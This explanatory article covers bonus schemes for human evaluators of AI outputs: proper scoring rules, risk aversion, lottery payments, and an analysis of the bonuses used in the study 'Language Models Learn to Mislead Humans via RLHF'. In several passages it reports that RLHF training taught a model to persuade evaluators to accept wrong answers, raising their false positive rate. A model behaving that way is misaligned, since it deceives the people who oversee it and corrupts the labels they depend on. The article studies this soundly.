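# Paying human evaluators of AI outputs for accuracy and confidence: how bonuses affect the certainty they report

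## Why are evaluators asked how sure they are, and why are they paid for it?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge whether an AI system's answer is right, whether a program it wrote works, or which of two replies is better. AI companies and researchers rely on this where no automatic test exists, and they usually pay for it. An *evaluator* is a person paid to judge whether an AI output is correct. Many researchers also ask evaluators how sure they are of each judgement, and some make the pay depend on the confidence they report. A *bonus scheme* is the rule for calculating a payment from the judgement, its stated confidence and the correct answer.

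### One judgement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers to reading questions. One screen showed an article about women in politics, a question about what drawback its author sees in the present role of emotion in politics, two possible answers, and a paragraph in which an AI language model argued for answer A. The evaluator had three minutes, too little for most people to read the passages in this task, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The evaluator chose among five options: A with 100% confidence, A with 75%, not sure (50%), B with 75%, or B with 100%. In a second task, students of computer science and electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program written by a model, and could run their own tests on it.

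Researchers score such judgements against a *gold label*, the answer they treat as correct. For the reading questions, it came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked the facts in single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot, and the gold label was the majority verdict of three specially trained people. Gold labels can be wrong, so calling a judgement "right" means only that it agrees with the gold label.

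An evaluator's *belief* is the probability she privately gives to her judgement being right. Her *stated confidence* is the level she reports. The two can differ for mundane reasons, such as having to round an 85% belief to fit a five-step scale, or because of how she is paid.

### What the labels are for

Researchers use the labels to measure how often people approve a model's outputs and what share of its wrong outputs they accept as correct, which is called the *false positive rate*. Developers also use the labels to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a *reward model*, a second AI system that learns to predict human ratings, and then adjust the language model until its outputs receive high predicted ratings.

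Mistakes in the labels can therefore end up in the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many datasets of human preferences between two replies. Random noise is probably a milder problem than a model learning to persuade people of wrong answers. This happened in one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, where RLHF barely improved the model's correctness on the reading questions, while its evaluators' false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

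### What confidence adds

Researchers often collect several judgements per item and go with the majority. Among Jain and colleagues' raters this raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a plain majority gives a guess the same weight as a certainty, and stated confidence offers a way to correct that. Suppose two evaluators call an answer correct with 60% confidence each, and a third calls it wrong with 95%. Assume that they judge independently, that correct and wrong answers are equally common to begin with, and that the three numbers are accurate probabilities. The odds that the answer is correct are then

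(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12,

which is a probability of about 11%. The lone dissenter wins. If, however, the dissenter says 95% about everything and is right only 60% of the time, the last factor should be 0.40 / 0.60. The odds become 1.5, and the majority wins after all.

Evaluation teams can also use confidence to choose which items to check again. Jain and colleagues did this with an AI rater, measuring its confidence as the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict. The AI rater alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A team could similarly send human labels with low confidence to an expert. Jain and colleagues also asked their human raters for confidence, on a four-step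 scale, but left those ratings out of the analysis.

Researchers also ask for confidence to find out whether evaluators are sure of their wrong answers. An evaluator who is sure has no reason to check again or ask for help, as a hesitant one might. In preliminary results, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in acceptances with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the students who judged the programs knew how hard the problems were and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

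### Calibration and discrimination

How useful stated confidence is for these purposes depends on its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are right. For example, three in four of the judgements marked 75% should be right. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, even if the numbers are too high or too low. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models, between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong.

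Take two invented evaluators, Ana and Ben, who make the same ten judgements and get seven of them right.

| Judgements | Against the gold label | Ana's stated confidence | Ben's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 100% | 70% |
| 6 and 7 | right | 90% | 70% |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 90% | 70% |

Ana discriminates well, because she marked all her errors 90% and everything she marked 100% was right. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Ana's seven right and three wrong judgements make 21 pairs. The right judgement has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6, so her AUROC is (15 + 3) / 21, or about 0.86. A perfect score is 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness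 would score 0.5 on average.

Her calibration is poor all the same. Of the five judgements she marked 90%, only two were right. Over all ten she claimed 95% on average and achieved 70%. Ben is the reverse case: he says 70% and is right 70% of the time, so his calibration is perfect, but his AUROC is 0.5 and his numbers give no hint of which judgements to check. If Ana had written 60% and 50% in place of 100% and 90%, her AUROC would stay the same, because only the order counts. (Ten judgements are far too few to measure either property in a real person.)

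Sending doubtful items to an expert requires only discrimination, so Ana's labels would work for that. The vote-weighting formula also needs calibrated numbers, so it would weight votes incorrectly if it used hers.

People who judge AI answers tend to be overconfident in them, as Ana was. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Their estimates were much further from the model's actual accuracy than its own internal confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

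### Why a flat wage may buy little effort

Commercial work of this kind commonly pays by the hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job-board page, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on such workers, describes a former content marketer who rated chatbot conversations for the data company Mercor, scoring how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. She first came to Mercor through an advertisement for work at $45 an hour or more, and the company required monitoring software on her computer. Such software can show that a person is working, but it can hardly show how carefully she reads.

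Liu and colleagues formalise the difficulty with a principal-agent model, the standard economic description of hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot see. The annotator, their word for an evaluator, treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise labels it at random. Her utility is

U = G(w) − E(η),

where w is her pay, G(w) is what the money is worth to her, and E(η) is the cost of taking care, which rises with η. Under a flat wage, w stays the same whatever η she chooses. The first term is then a constant, and she does best by making the second as small as possible, at η = 0, where every label is a coin flip. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

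Real evaluators do better than the model predicts. Jain and colleagues paid raters an hourly wage, with no reward for accuracy in the main experiments, yet the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, as the pool gained practice. They had also explained to the raters why checking AI outputs matters, hoping to motivate them by more than money. Wages are also rarely independent of performance, because people can lose the job for bad work. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the AI. They hired 20 students for the programming task and kept 10, screening out those who cheated or were too careless.

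The threat of dismissal only works if somebody can detect bad work, which is expensive. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a careless one reasonably reliably. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. They propose a cheaper check, which is to show annotators some items twice and see whether the two labels agree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write that current practice relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks, and propose a bonus for passing test questions hidden among the ordinary ones. Workers may also not know what the checks reward. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers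 in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among their problems.

AI assistance adds to the temptation to skip the work, because an annotator can accept a suggested label without checking it for mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting deliberately wrong AI suggestions in some tasks and paying a bonus to people who give the right label anyway. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface so that students could not paste the code into ChatGPT.

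### The main forms of pay

Many researchers therefore add a bonus to the wage. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI systems. They found base pay in 83, a bonus in 52, and both in 47. The examples in the table come from their review.

| Form of pay | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | The same sum whatever the labels | $2.50 for taking part |
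| Bonus per correct label | A fixed sum for each label that matches the gold label | 5 cents per correctly labelled review, on top of $2.50 |
| Bonus that also depends on confidence | A sum that varies with correctness and with stated confidence | A bonus based on the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probability and outcome |
| Threshold bonus | A lump sum for accuracy above a set level | $5 for accuracy above 65%, on top of $1 |
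| Prize for the top scorer | A sum for the best performers only | Large bonuses for the two annotators who earned the most play money |

Some schemes mix these forms or add a penalty. In one study, participants gained 5 cents for a correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Kaur and colleagues found that researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and that only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

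A bonus can be too small to change how much effort evaluators make. If an evaluator can guess right half the time, finding the answer instead earns her, on average, only 2.5 cents more from a 5-cent bonus. If that takes two extra minutes of reading, the extra work pays 75 cents an hour.

Larger bonuses can also have little effect. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. On the sentences where the AI rater was least confident, unassisted raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within that set, accuracy on the sentences the AI rater had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this was one of several comparisons and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Raters offered the bonus also seemed to spend longer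 on each sentence. The effect may have been weak because a rater who expects to finish far below 80% would earn nothing extra by improving a little.

These difficulties aren't specific to confidence, but a bonus that depends on stated confidence adds one that is. It rewards an evaluator for finding the answer, but the amount also depends on the confidence level she chooses. If the bonus follows what is called a proper scoring rule, she earns most on average by stating her true belief. With other bonuses, someone who thinks she is 70% likely to be right may earn most by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues' bonus for judging programs was not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage the students from choosing 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence labels as true probabilities. A student who marked a program as correct with 100% confidence may have been certain,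 or she may have had a good hunch and a reason to overstate it.

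## Which payments make honest confidence the best answer?

Suppose an evaluator has judged an AI answer to be correct, gives herself a 70% chance of being right, and wants to earn the most she can on average. Whether she should state 70% depends on the bonus scheme. In the formulas below, p is the chance she gives herself of being right and r is the confidence she states. With only two possible verdicts, p and r both lie between 50% and 100%, because someone who thinks her verdict is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

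### Paying in proportion to confidence

A natural idea is to pay the evaluator, in dollars, the probability she placed on the true answer. If she states r, she has placed r on her own verdict and 1 − r on the other, so she receives r when she is right and 1 − r when she is wrong. With a belief of 70%, her average pay is

0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

Suppose an evaluator who states confidence r earns r dollars if she is right and 1 − r dollars if she is wrong. If she is 70% sure, stating 70% earns her 58 cents on average, and stating 100% earns her 70 cents. For any true belief p, her average pay is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r, which rises with r whenever p is above 50%. An evaluator who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure therefore both earn the most by claiming certainty. If evaluators report whatever pays most, their confidence labels are all identical and therefore useless.

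Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score. They show that it also fails for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where a forecaster gains by overstating the probability of the values she thinks most likely.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report earns more on average than an honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. Only a strictly proper rule gives an evaluator a financial reason to state her confidence honestly. A fixed bonus per correct label is proper but not strictly proper, because she earns the same bonus whatever confidence she states.

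### The quadratic rule

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system, since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Turned into a bonus of at most $1, the rule pays

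1 − (1 − r)² if the evaluator is right, and 1 − r² if she is wrong.

Her expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

She controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. She therefore earns the most on average by reporting her true belief, and any other report lowers her average pay by the square of the gap between r and p. If she is 70% confident, she earns an average of 79 cents by reporting 70% and 70 cents by reporting 100%.

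Small misreports cost an evaluator almost nothing. If she is 70% confident but reports 75%, she loses a quarter of a cent on average, and even with a maximum bonus of $10 she would lose only 2.5 cents. A habit of rounding or a wish to look competent can easily outweigh that loss.

The quadratic rule pays for both calibration and discrimination. In the previous section's invented example, Ben, who always stated 70%, would average 79 cents per judgement. Ana, who stated 100% or 90%, would average 75.5 cents, because her better discrimination doesn't make up for her overconfidence. If she had written 50% wherever she wrote 90%, she would have averaged 87.5 cents.

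An evaluator who has no idea can state 50% and collect 75 cents for certain, because right and wrong judgements then pay the same. An employer who finds that too generous can multiply all payments by a positive number and add or subtract a constant. Bickel (2007) notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper under such changes. For instance, paying 1 − 4(1 − r)² for a right judgement and 1 − 4r² for a wrong one gives nothing for a stated 50% and still gives $1 for a right judgement at 100%, but an evaluator who is wrong at 100% loses $3.

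Other changes can mean that honest confidence is no longer the best answer. Suppose an employer pays $5 whenever the original quadratic score on a judgement is at least 0.95, and nothing otherwise. An evaluator who is right reaches that score only if she stated about 78% or more. If she is 60% confident, reporting 60% earns her nothing whether she is right or wrong, while reporting 80% gives her a 60% chance of $5. Gneiting and Raftery point out a similar problem in meteorology, where agencies often convert scores into "skill scores" that measure improvement over a reference forecast. These are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

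### The logarithmic rule

The other classic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability placed on the true answer. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Good's *Rational Decisions*, a paper from 1952 based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. The evaluator receives a + b ln(r) if she is right and a + b ln(1 − r) if she is wrong, where a and b are constants and b is positive. The slope of her expected pay as she raises r is

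b × [p / r − (1 − p) / (1 − r)],

which is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p, and negative above it. So honesty is again the single best report.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. The table follows Bickel in scaling both rules so that a stated confidence of 50% pays nothing and a correct judgement at 100% pays $1.

| Stated confidence | Quadratic, right | Quadratic, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
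|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 70% | $0.64 | −$0.96 | $0.49 | −$0.74 |
| 90% | $0.96 | −$2.24 | $0.85 | −$2.32 |
| 99% | $1.00 | −$2.92 | $0.99 | −$5.64 |
| 100% | $1.00 | −$3.00 | $1.00 | unlimited loss |

The logarithmic rule can impose an unlimited loss, which no one can collect from a freelancer. An employer who wants to use the rule can forbid reports above, say, 99%. Evaluators who are more confident than that will report 99%, and everyone else still has an incentive to report their true confidence.

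Unlimited penalties are more workable in an exam. Bickel describes a Stanford graduate course in decision analysis that used logarithmic scoring for a 15-question midterm. Students assigned a probability to each of four possible answers. An advantage of the logarithmic rule is that, with more than two possible answers, it is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer. Under the quadratic rule, two students who both gave the correct answer 50% can receive different marks, depending on how they spread the other 50%. This difference disappears when an evaluator chooses between only two verdicts.

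### Menus with a few options

Evaluators often choose from a short list of confidence levels, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. Suppose an option pays A if the judgement is right and B if it is wrong. Its expected pay is

B + (A − B) × p,

which is a straight line when plotted against belief. An evaluator who maximises her expected pay picks the option whose line is highest at her belief, and she changes options where the highest lines cross.

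Certainty-based marking, a scheme for student tests, is a good example. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes its use in physiology teaching at University College London. Students attach a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3 to each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks accordingly, and a wrong answer earns 0, −2 or −6. The expected marks are

- level 1: p
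- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

Levels 1 and 2 are equally good when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3, or about 67%. Levels 2 and 3 are equally good when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 80%.

| Belief | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2 |
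| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 3 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

Gardner-Medwin told students these switching points and calls the scheme proper, because a student cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating her confidence. A student who chooses level 2 reveals only that her confidence is between 67% and 80%, and the scheme doesn't reward her for being more exact. In early trials, the share of right answers at each level fell within the intended range. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports that the university later used the scheme in 17 medical exams.

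*Using certainty-based marking*, from the documentation for the widely used teaching platform Moodle, advises against relying on words such as "sure" to define the certainty levels, because people understand them differently. The marks define the levels instead, and this is true even if the labels are percentages. If the button for level 2 read "95%", a student who wanted the most marks would still press it when they thought their chance of being right was between 67% and 80%.

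A badly chosen payment can also make an option useless. If the penalty for a wrong answer at level 2 were 4 marks instead of 2, its expected value would be 6p − 4. At every value of p, at least one of the other two levels would have a higher expected value. Students who understood the marks would never choose level 2, and a teacher might wrongly conclude that nobody was moderately sure.

An employer who wants percentage labels to mean what they say can take the payments from the quadratic rule. For labels of 50%, 75% and 100%, and a maximum of $1, these are:

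| Label | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 75% | $0.9375 | $0.4375 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Under the quadratic rule, the evaluator's expected bonus falls with the square of the gap between her report and her belief, so she does best by choosing the label nearest to her belief. She switches from 50% to 75% at a belief of 62.5%, and from 75% to 100% at 87.5%, so even under this rule a "100%" label may come from someone who is only 88% sure.

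The same picture of straight lines explains why strictly proper rules exist at all, and how to make new ones. Under a rule that allows any report between 0% and 100%, each report has its own line of expected pay. For the quadratic rule, the highest points of all these lines form the curve 1 − p(1 − p), and the line for each report r touches that curve exactly at p = r. Any curve that bends upwards in this way (a strictly convex function) lies above its tangents, so it can serve as the starting point for a rule. If G is the curve and G′ its slope, the payments are

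G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if right, and G(r) − rG′(r) if wrong.

Subject to some technical conditions, every strictly proper rule for two outcomes has this form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the result for any finite number of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery with its complete extension. In 1971, the economist and statistician Leonard Savage made such rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. Because there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, employers can pick one that pays more for the distinctions they care about, such as the one between 90% and 99%.

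### What risk aversion does

So far we have assumed that the evaluator cares only about her average pay. Many people would accept a somewhat lower average in exchange for a surer payment, which economists call *risk aversion*. They usually model it with a utility function, u, that rises more and more slowly as pay increases, so an extra cent matters more when pay is low. The evaluator then maximises her expected utility, the average of u over the possible payments.

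Take square-root utility and the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1. An evaluator with a belief of 80% chooses r to maximise

0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²).

Her best report is about 74%. Reporting 80% would pay her 96 cents if she is right and 36 cents if she is wrong, while reporting 74% would pay her 93 and 45 cents. The lower report reduces her average payment by less than half a cent but pays her 9 cents more when she is wrong.

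Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens generally. For two outcomes, and under mild assumptions about the rule, a risk-averse person states a probability between 50% and her belief whenever her belief lies strictly between 50% and 100%. The more risk-averse she is, the closer she moves to 50%. Her best report satisfies

r = p × u′(right) / [p × u′(right) + (1 − p) × u′(wrong)],

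where u′(right) and u′(wrong) are the values to her of a little extra money after a right and a wrong judgement. She earns less when she is wrong, so u′(wrong) is larger. She therefore reports as if being wrong were more likely than she thinks it is.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Bickel finds that the distortion is minor in many situations and, for the type of utility function he studies, smallest under the logarithmic rule. But he also cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler, using a different utility function, in which a person who is 90% confident reports only about 64%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller are more worried than Bickel, partly because experiments have found considerable risk aversion even with small sums.

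An evaluator's best report depends partly on whether she considers the bonus alone or together with her other money. In the square-root example, she treats the bonus as if it were all the money she had. If she mentally adds it to $10 she has already earned, her best report is 79.6%, almost her true belief.

Changing the size of the bonus doesn't reliably help. With square-root utility and no other income, she states 74% whether the maximum is $1 or $100. For other utility functions, larger stakes can increase or reduce the distortion. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a formula for the logarithmic rule combined with exponential utility, a form in which risk aversion does not depend on wealth. If α measures risk aversion and b the size of the stakes, then

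r = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1 / (1 + αb))].

When αb = 1, an evaluator who is 80% confident reports 67%. As b approaches zero, the report approaches 80%, but the money at stake also approaches zero, so the bonus gives the evaluator little reason to think carefully about the answer.

Risk aversion also moves the switching points of a menu. On the three-label menu above, an evaluator with square-root utility switches from 50% to 75% when she is 67% sure, and from 75% to 100% when she is 95% sure. If she is 90% sure, she marks 75%, while a risk-neutral colleague with the same belief marks 100%. An employer who saw only the labels could mistake their different attitudes to risk for a difference in knowledge. People who enjoy risk state probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

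An employer who knew an evaluator's utility function could adjust the payments to cancel out its effect. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues develop a way to correct for risk attitudes and show in an experiment that it is feasible. Measuring each person's risk attitude takes extra work, though, and another method doesn't require it.

### Paying in chances of a prize

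Risk aversion distorts reports because an evaluator can give up some of a high payment in one case to get a better payment in the other. She can't make this trade if there is only one prize and her report affects only her chance of winning it.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used a bonus of this kind in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants recruited through the website Prolific answered ten yes/no questions and stated, from 0 to 100, the probability that each answer was correct. The bonus depended on one randomly picked question. For that question, a computer drew a number X between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let c be the participant's stated confidence.

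- If X was below c, she won $5 if her answer was correct.
- Otherwise, she won $5 with probability X, whether or not her answer was correct.

A participant who is 70% sure of her answer would rather bet on it than on the computer's lottery if X is 0.6, since the lottery would give her only a 60% chance of winning. If X is 0.8, she would rather have the lottery. Stating 70% gets her the better bet in both cases. If she states 50%, she gets the lottery when X is 0.6, and if she states 90%, she has to rely on her answer when X is 0.8. Whatever X is, no other report gives her a better chance of winning than the honest one.

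Her overall chance of winning confirms this. For values of X from 0 to c, she wins with probability p. For values from c to 1, she wins with probability X. Adding these up gives

pc + (1 − c²) / 2 = (1 + p²) / 2 − (c − p)² / 2,

which is highest at c = p. It contains the same squared gap as the quadratic rule, but in chances of winning where the quadratic rule has money. With a belief of 70%, she has a 74.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 70% chance if she claims certainty.

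Risk aversion no longer matters, because she can end up with only two amounts. Her expected utility is

u($0) + [u($5) − u($0)] × (chance of winning).

As long as she prefers $5 to nothing, the term in square brackets is positive, and she does best by making her chance of winning as large as possible. The evaluator with square-root utility, who stated 74% under the quadratic rule, should now state 80%. (Sun and colleagues also describe the bonus as at most $3, on top of $2 in base pay. If the $5 includes the base pay, the two amounts are $5 and $2, and the argument is the same.)

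Any bounded proper scoring rule can be converted from a payment into a chance at a prize. Sandroni and Shmaya state the general principle that a person receives either a larger or a smaller reward, and the scoring rule sets her odds of getting the larger one. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), she wins the larger prize if her prediction error is smaller than a random number. If the error is squared and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, stating 80% gives her a 96% chance of the prize if she is right and a 36% chance if she is wrong. Under the quadratic rule, she received 96 cents if she was right and 36 cents if she was wrong.

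Some researchers present the choice as a list. In each row, the evaluator chooses between a prize if the answer is right and a lottery that pays the same prize with a stated probability, such as 60%, 65% or 70%. The row where she switches to the lottery shows her belief to within one step. Healy and Kagel trace the lottery methods back to work by Marschak in 1963 and Savage in 1971.

The argument for honesty still assumes that the evaluator understands the rule, or at least trusts advice that honesty pays, and that she believes the draw is fair and unaffected by her report. Sun and colleagues let only people who had passed a three-question comprehension test take part. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found experimental evidence that lottery payments remove the effect of risk aversion under the quadratic rule.

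The evaluator must also treat her own uncertainty like the known odds of a lottery. Some people would rather bet on a known probability than on their own judgement. If such a person considers an 80% hunch no better than a 75% lottery, she will state 75%. Others give some probabilities too much or too little weight. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that under ordinary proper rules, such people report these weights instead of their beliefs. A lottery payment can avoid this misweighting problem if the evaluator compares her answer with each possible lottery separately, because she still prefers a 70% chance to a 60% one.

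The gold label decides the payment, so an honest report should also reflect how likely the label is to be wrong. If an evaluator is certain that an answer is wrong but knows that one gold label in ten is mistaken, her best report is about 90%.

Finally, the confidence an evaluator reports must affect only the bonus. A freelancer may suspect that clients rehire people who sound sure of themselves, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. Under Sun and colleagues' scheme, a participant who is 70% sure but claims to be 100% sure lowers her chance of winning $5 by 4.5 percentage points if that question is picked, a loss of 22.5 cents. Only one question in ten is picked, so the exaggeration costs her about 2 cents on average.

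## What did the bonus in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reward?

Wen and colleagues used a different bonus for each of their two tasks. For reading questions, the bonus depended only on whether the evaluator was right. For programs, it also depended on the evaluator's stated confidence, but evaluators earned the most on average by always claiming to be certain. Both bonuses rewarded evaluators for finding the correct answer, but not for reporting honestly how sure they were.

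### What each judgement paid

Evaluators chose from five options in both tasks. For a program, these were wrong (100%), wrong (75%), unsure (50%), correct (75%) and correct (100%).

| Task | Stated confidence | Pay if the evaluator is right | Pay if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading question | 75% or 100% | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Program | 100% | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| Program | 75% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
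| Program | 50% (unsure) | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The columns refer to the evaluator's judgement. A student who reported 100% confidence earned $9 for marking a faulty program as wrong and $1 for marking it as correct. Wen and colleagues don't say how much "I'm not sure" earned on a reading question.

The low pay for "unsure" is understandable, because a student who could earn a decent sum for it might have stopped testing the program early. Wen and colleagues say their scoring rule is not proper because they wanted to discourage that answer, and they therefore warn about the confidence labels.

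### The reading bonus ignored confidence

Let q be the chance an evaluator gives to the side she chooses. (Unlike p in the previous section, q can be below 50%, because she could choose the side she thinks less likely.) Her average pay for a reading question, in dollars, is

1.50 + 1.50q,

whether she marks 75% or 100%. She has a reason to choose the likelier answer, but no financial reason to think about which of the two labels fits her belief. She may still label honestly, since honesty costs her nothing. Exaggeration costs her nothing either, so a habit of sounding sure, or a wish to impress the client, could decide the label.

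The reading bonus was also a modest reward for effort. The *effort premium* is the extra expected pay an evaluator earns by finding the answer instead of guessing. Guessing earned $2.25 per question on average and finding the answer earned $3.00, so the premium was 75 cents for up to three minutes of reading. Few evaluators could have earned all of it in that time. Before RLHF, they were right 57% to 59% of the time, which earned them only 11 to 14 cents more per question than guessing.

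### Claiming certainty always paid best for programs

For programs, the student's average pay in dollars depended on the option she chose:

- 100%: 9q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 8q
- 75%: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q
- unsure: 2.

"Unsure" pays the student $2. The 75% option also pays $2 if she is wrong, but $4 if she is right, so she can only gain by picking a side.

Moving from 75% to 100% gains her $5 if she is right and costs her $1 if she is wrong. This raises her expected bonus whenever 1 + 8q is greater than 2 + 2q, that is, when q is above 1/6, or about 17%. With only two possible verdicts, the side she favours always has a probability of at least 50%, so moving to 100% always raises her expected bonus.

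| Belief in the chosen side | Unsure | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 60% | $2.00 | $3.20 | $5.80 |
| 75% | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| 90% | $2.00 | $3.80 | $8.20 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |

A student who is 75% sure and says so earns, on average, half of what she would earn by claiming certainty. By comparison, the small misreports discussed under the quadratic rule cost an evaluator fractions of a cent.

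The cause is the mild penalty for being confidently wrong. In certainty-based marking, a student who moves from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark if she is right and loses four if she is wrong. In the programming bonus, the gain from the equivalent move was five times the loss. An employer can discourage "unsure" without such a mild penalty, by paying little for 50% but making a confident mistake expensive enough that 75% is the best choice at some levels of belief.

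A student who maximises her average pay would treat the programming scheme as a plain bonus of $9 for a right judgement and $1 for a wrong one. She would ignore the three middle options and report 100% confidence whether she had proved a program faulty or was guessing.

The scheme rewarded accuracy fairly strongly. A student who guessed and claimed certainty earned $5 per program on average, while one who knew the answer earned $9. Students spent about nine minutes on each program, so the $4 difference was worth roughly $26 an hour. Before RLHF, they were right about 69% of the time. At that accuracy, a student who always claimed certainty would have earned $1.50 more per program than by guessing. These figures assume that each student had a fixed number of programs to judge. If students could have taken on more programs by finishing early, quick guesses at $5 each would have been tempting.

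### How much risk aversion would it take to choose 75%?

Marking 100% is a gamble between $9 and $1, while marking 75% is a gamble between $4 and $2. A sufficiently risk-averse student would prefer the second, even though it pays less on average. Economists often measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, here called γ, in the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or u(x) = ln(x) when γ = 1,

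where x is the payment. At γ = 0 the student cares only about her average pay. At γ = 0.5 she has the square-root utility of the earlier examples, and higher values mean that she dislikes risk more.

Suppose a student is only 50% sure, and assume for now that she considers only the payment for this one program, not her other money. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), claiming 100% confidence is worth as much to her as a sure payment of √(9 × 1) = $3.00, while claiming 75% is worth √(4 × 2), or about $2.83. She therefore still claims certainty, and claiming 75% becomes better for her only once γ exceeds about 1.1.

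Students who are surer of their judgement need to be more risk-averse before they choose 75%:

| Coefficient γ | Belief above which 100% is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 94% |

"Unsure" is never the best choice, even for a very risk-averse student, because the 75% option pays at least $2 whatever happens. A student who marked a program "unsure" either hadn't worked out the payments or cared about something besides money.

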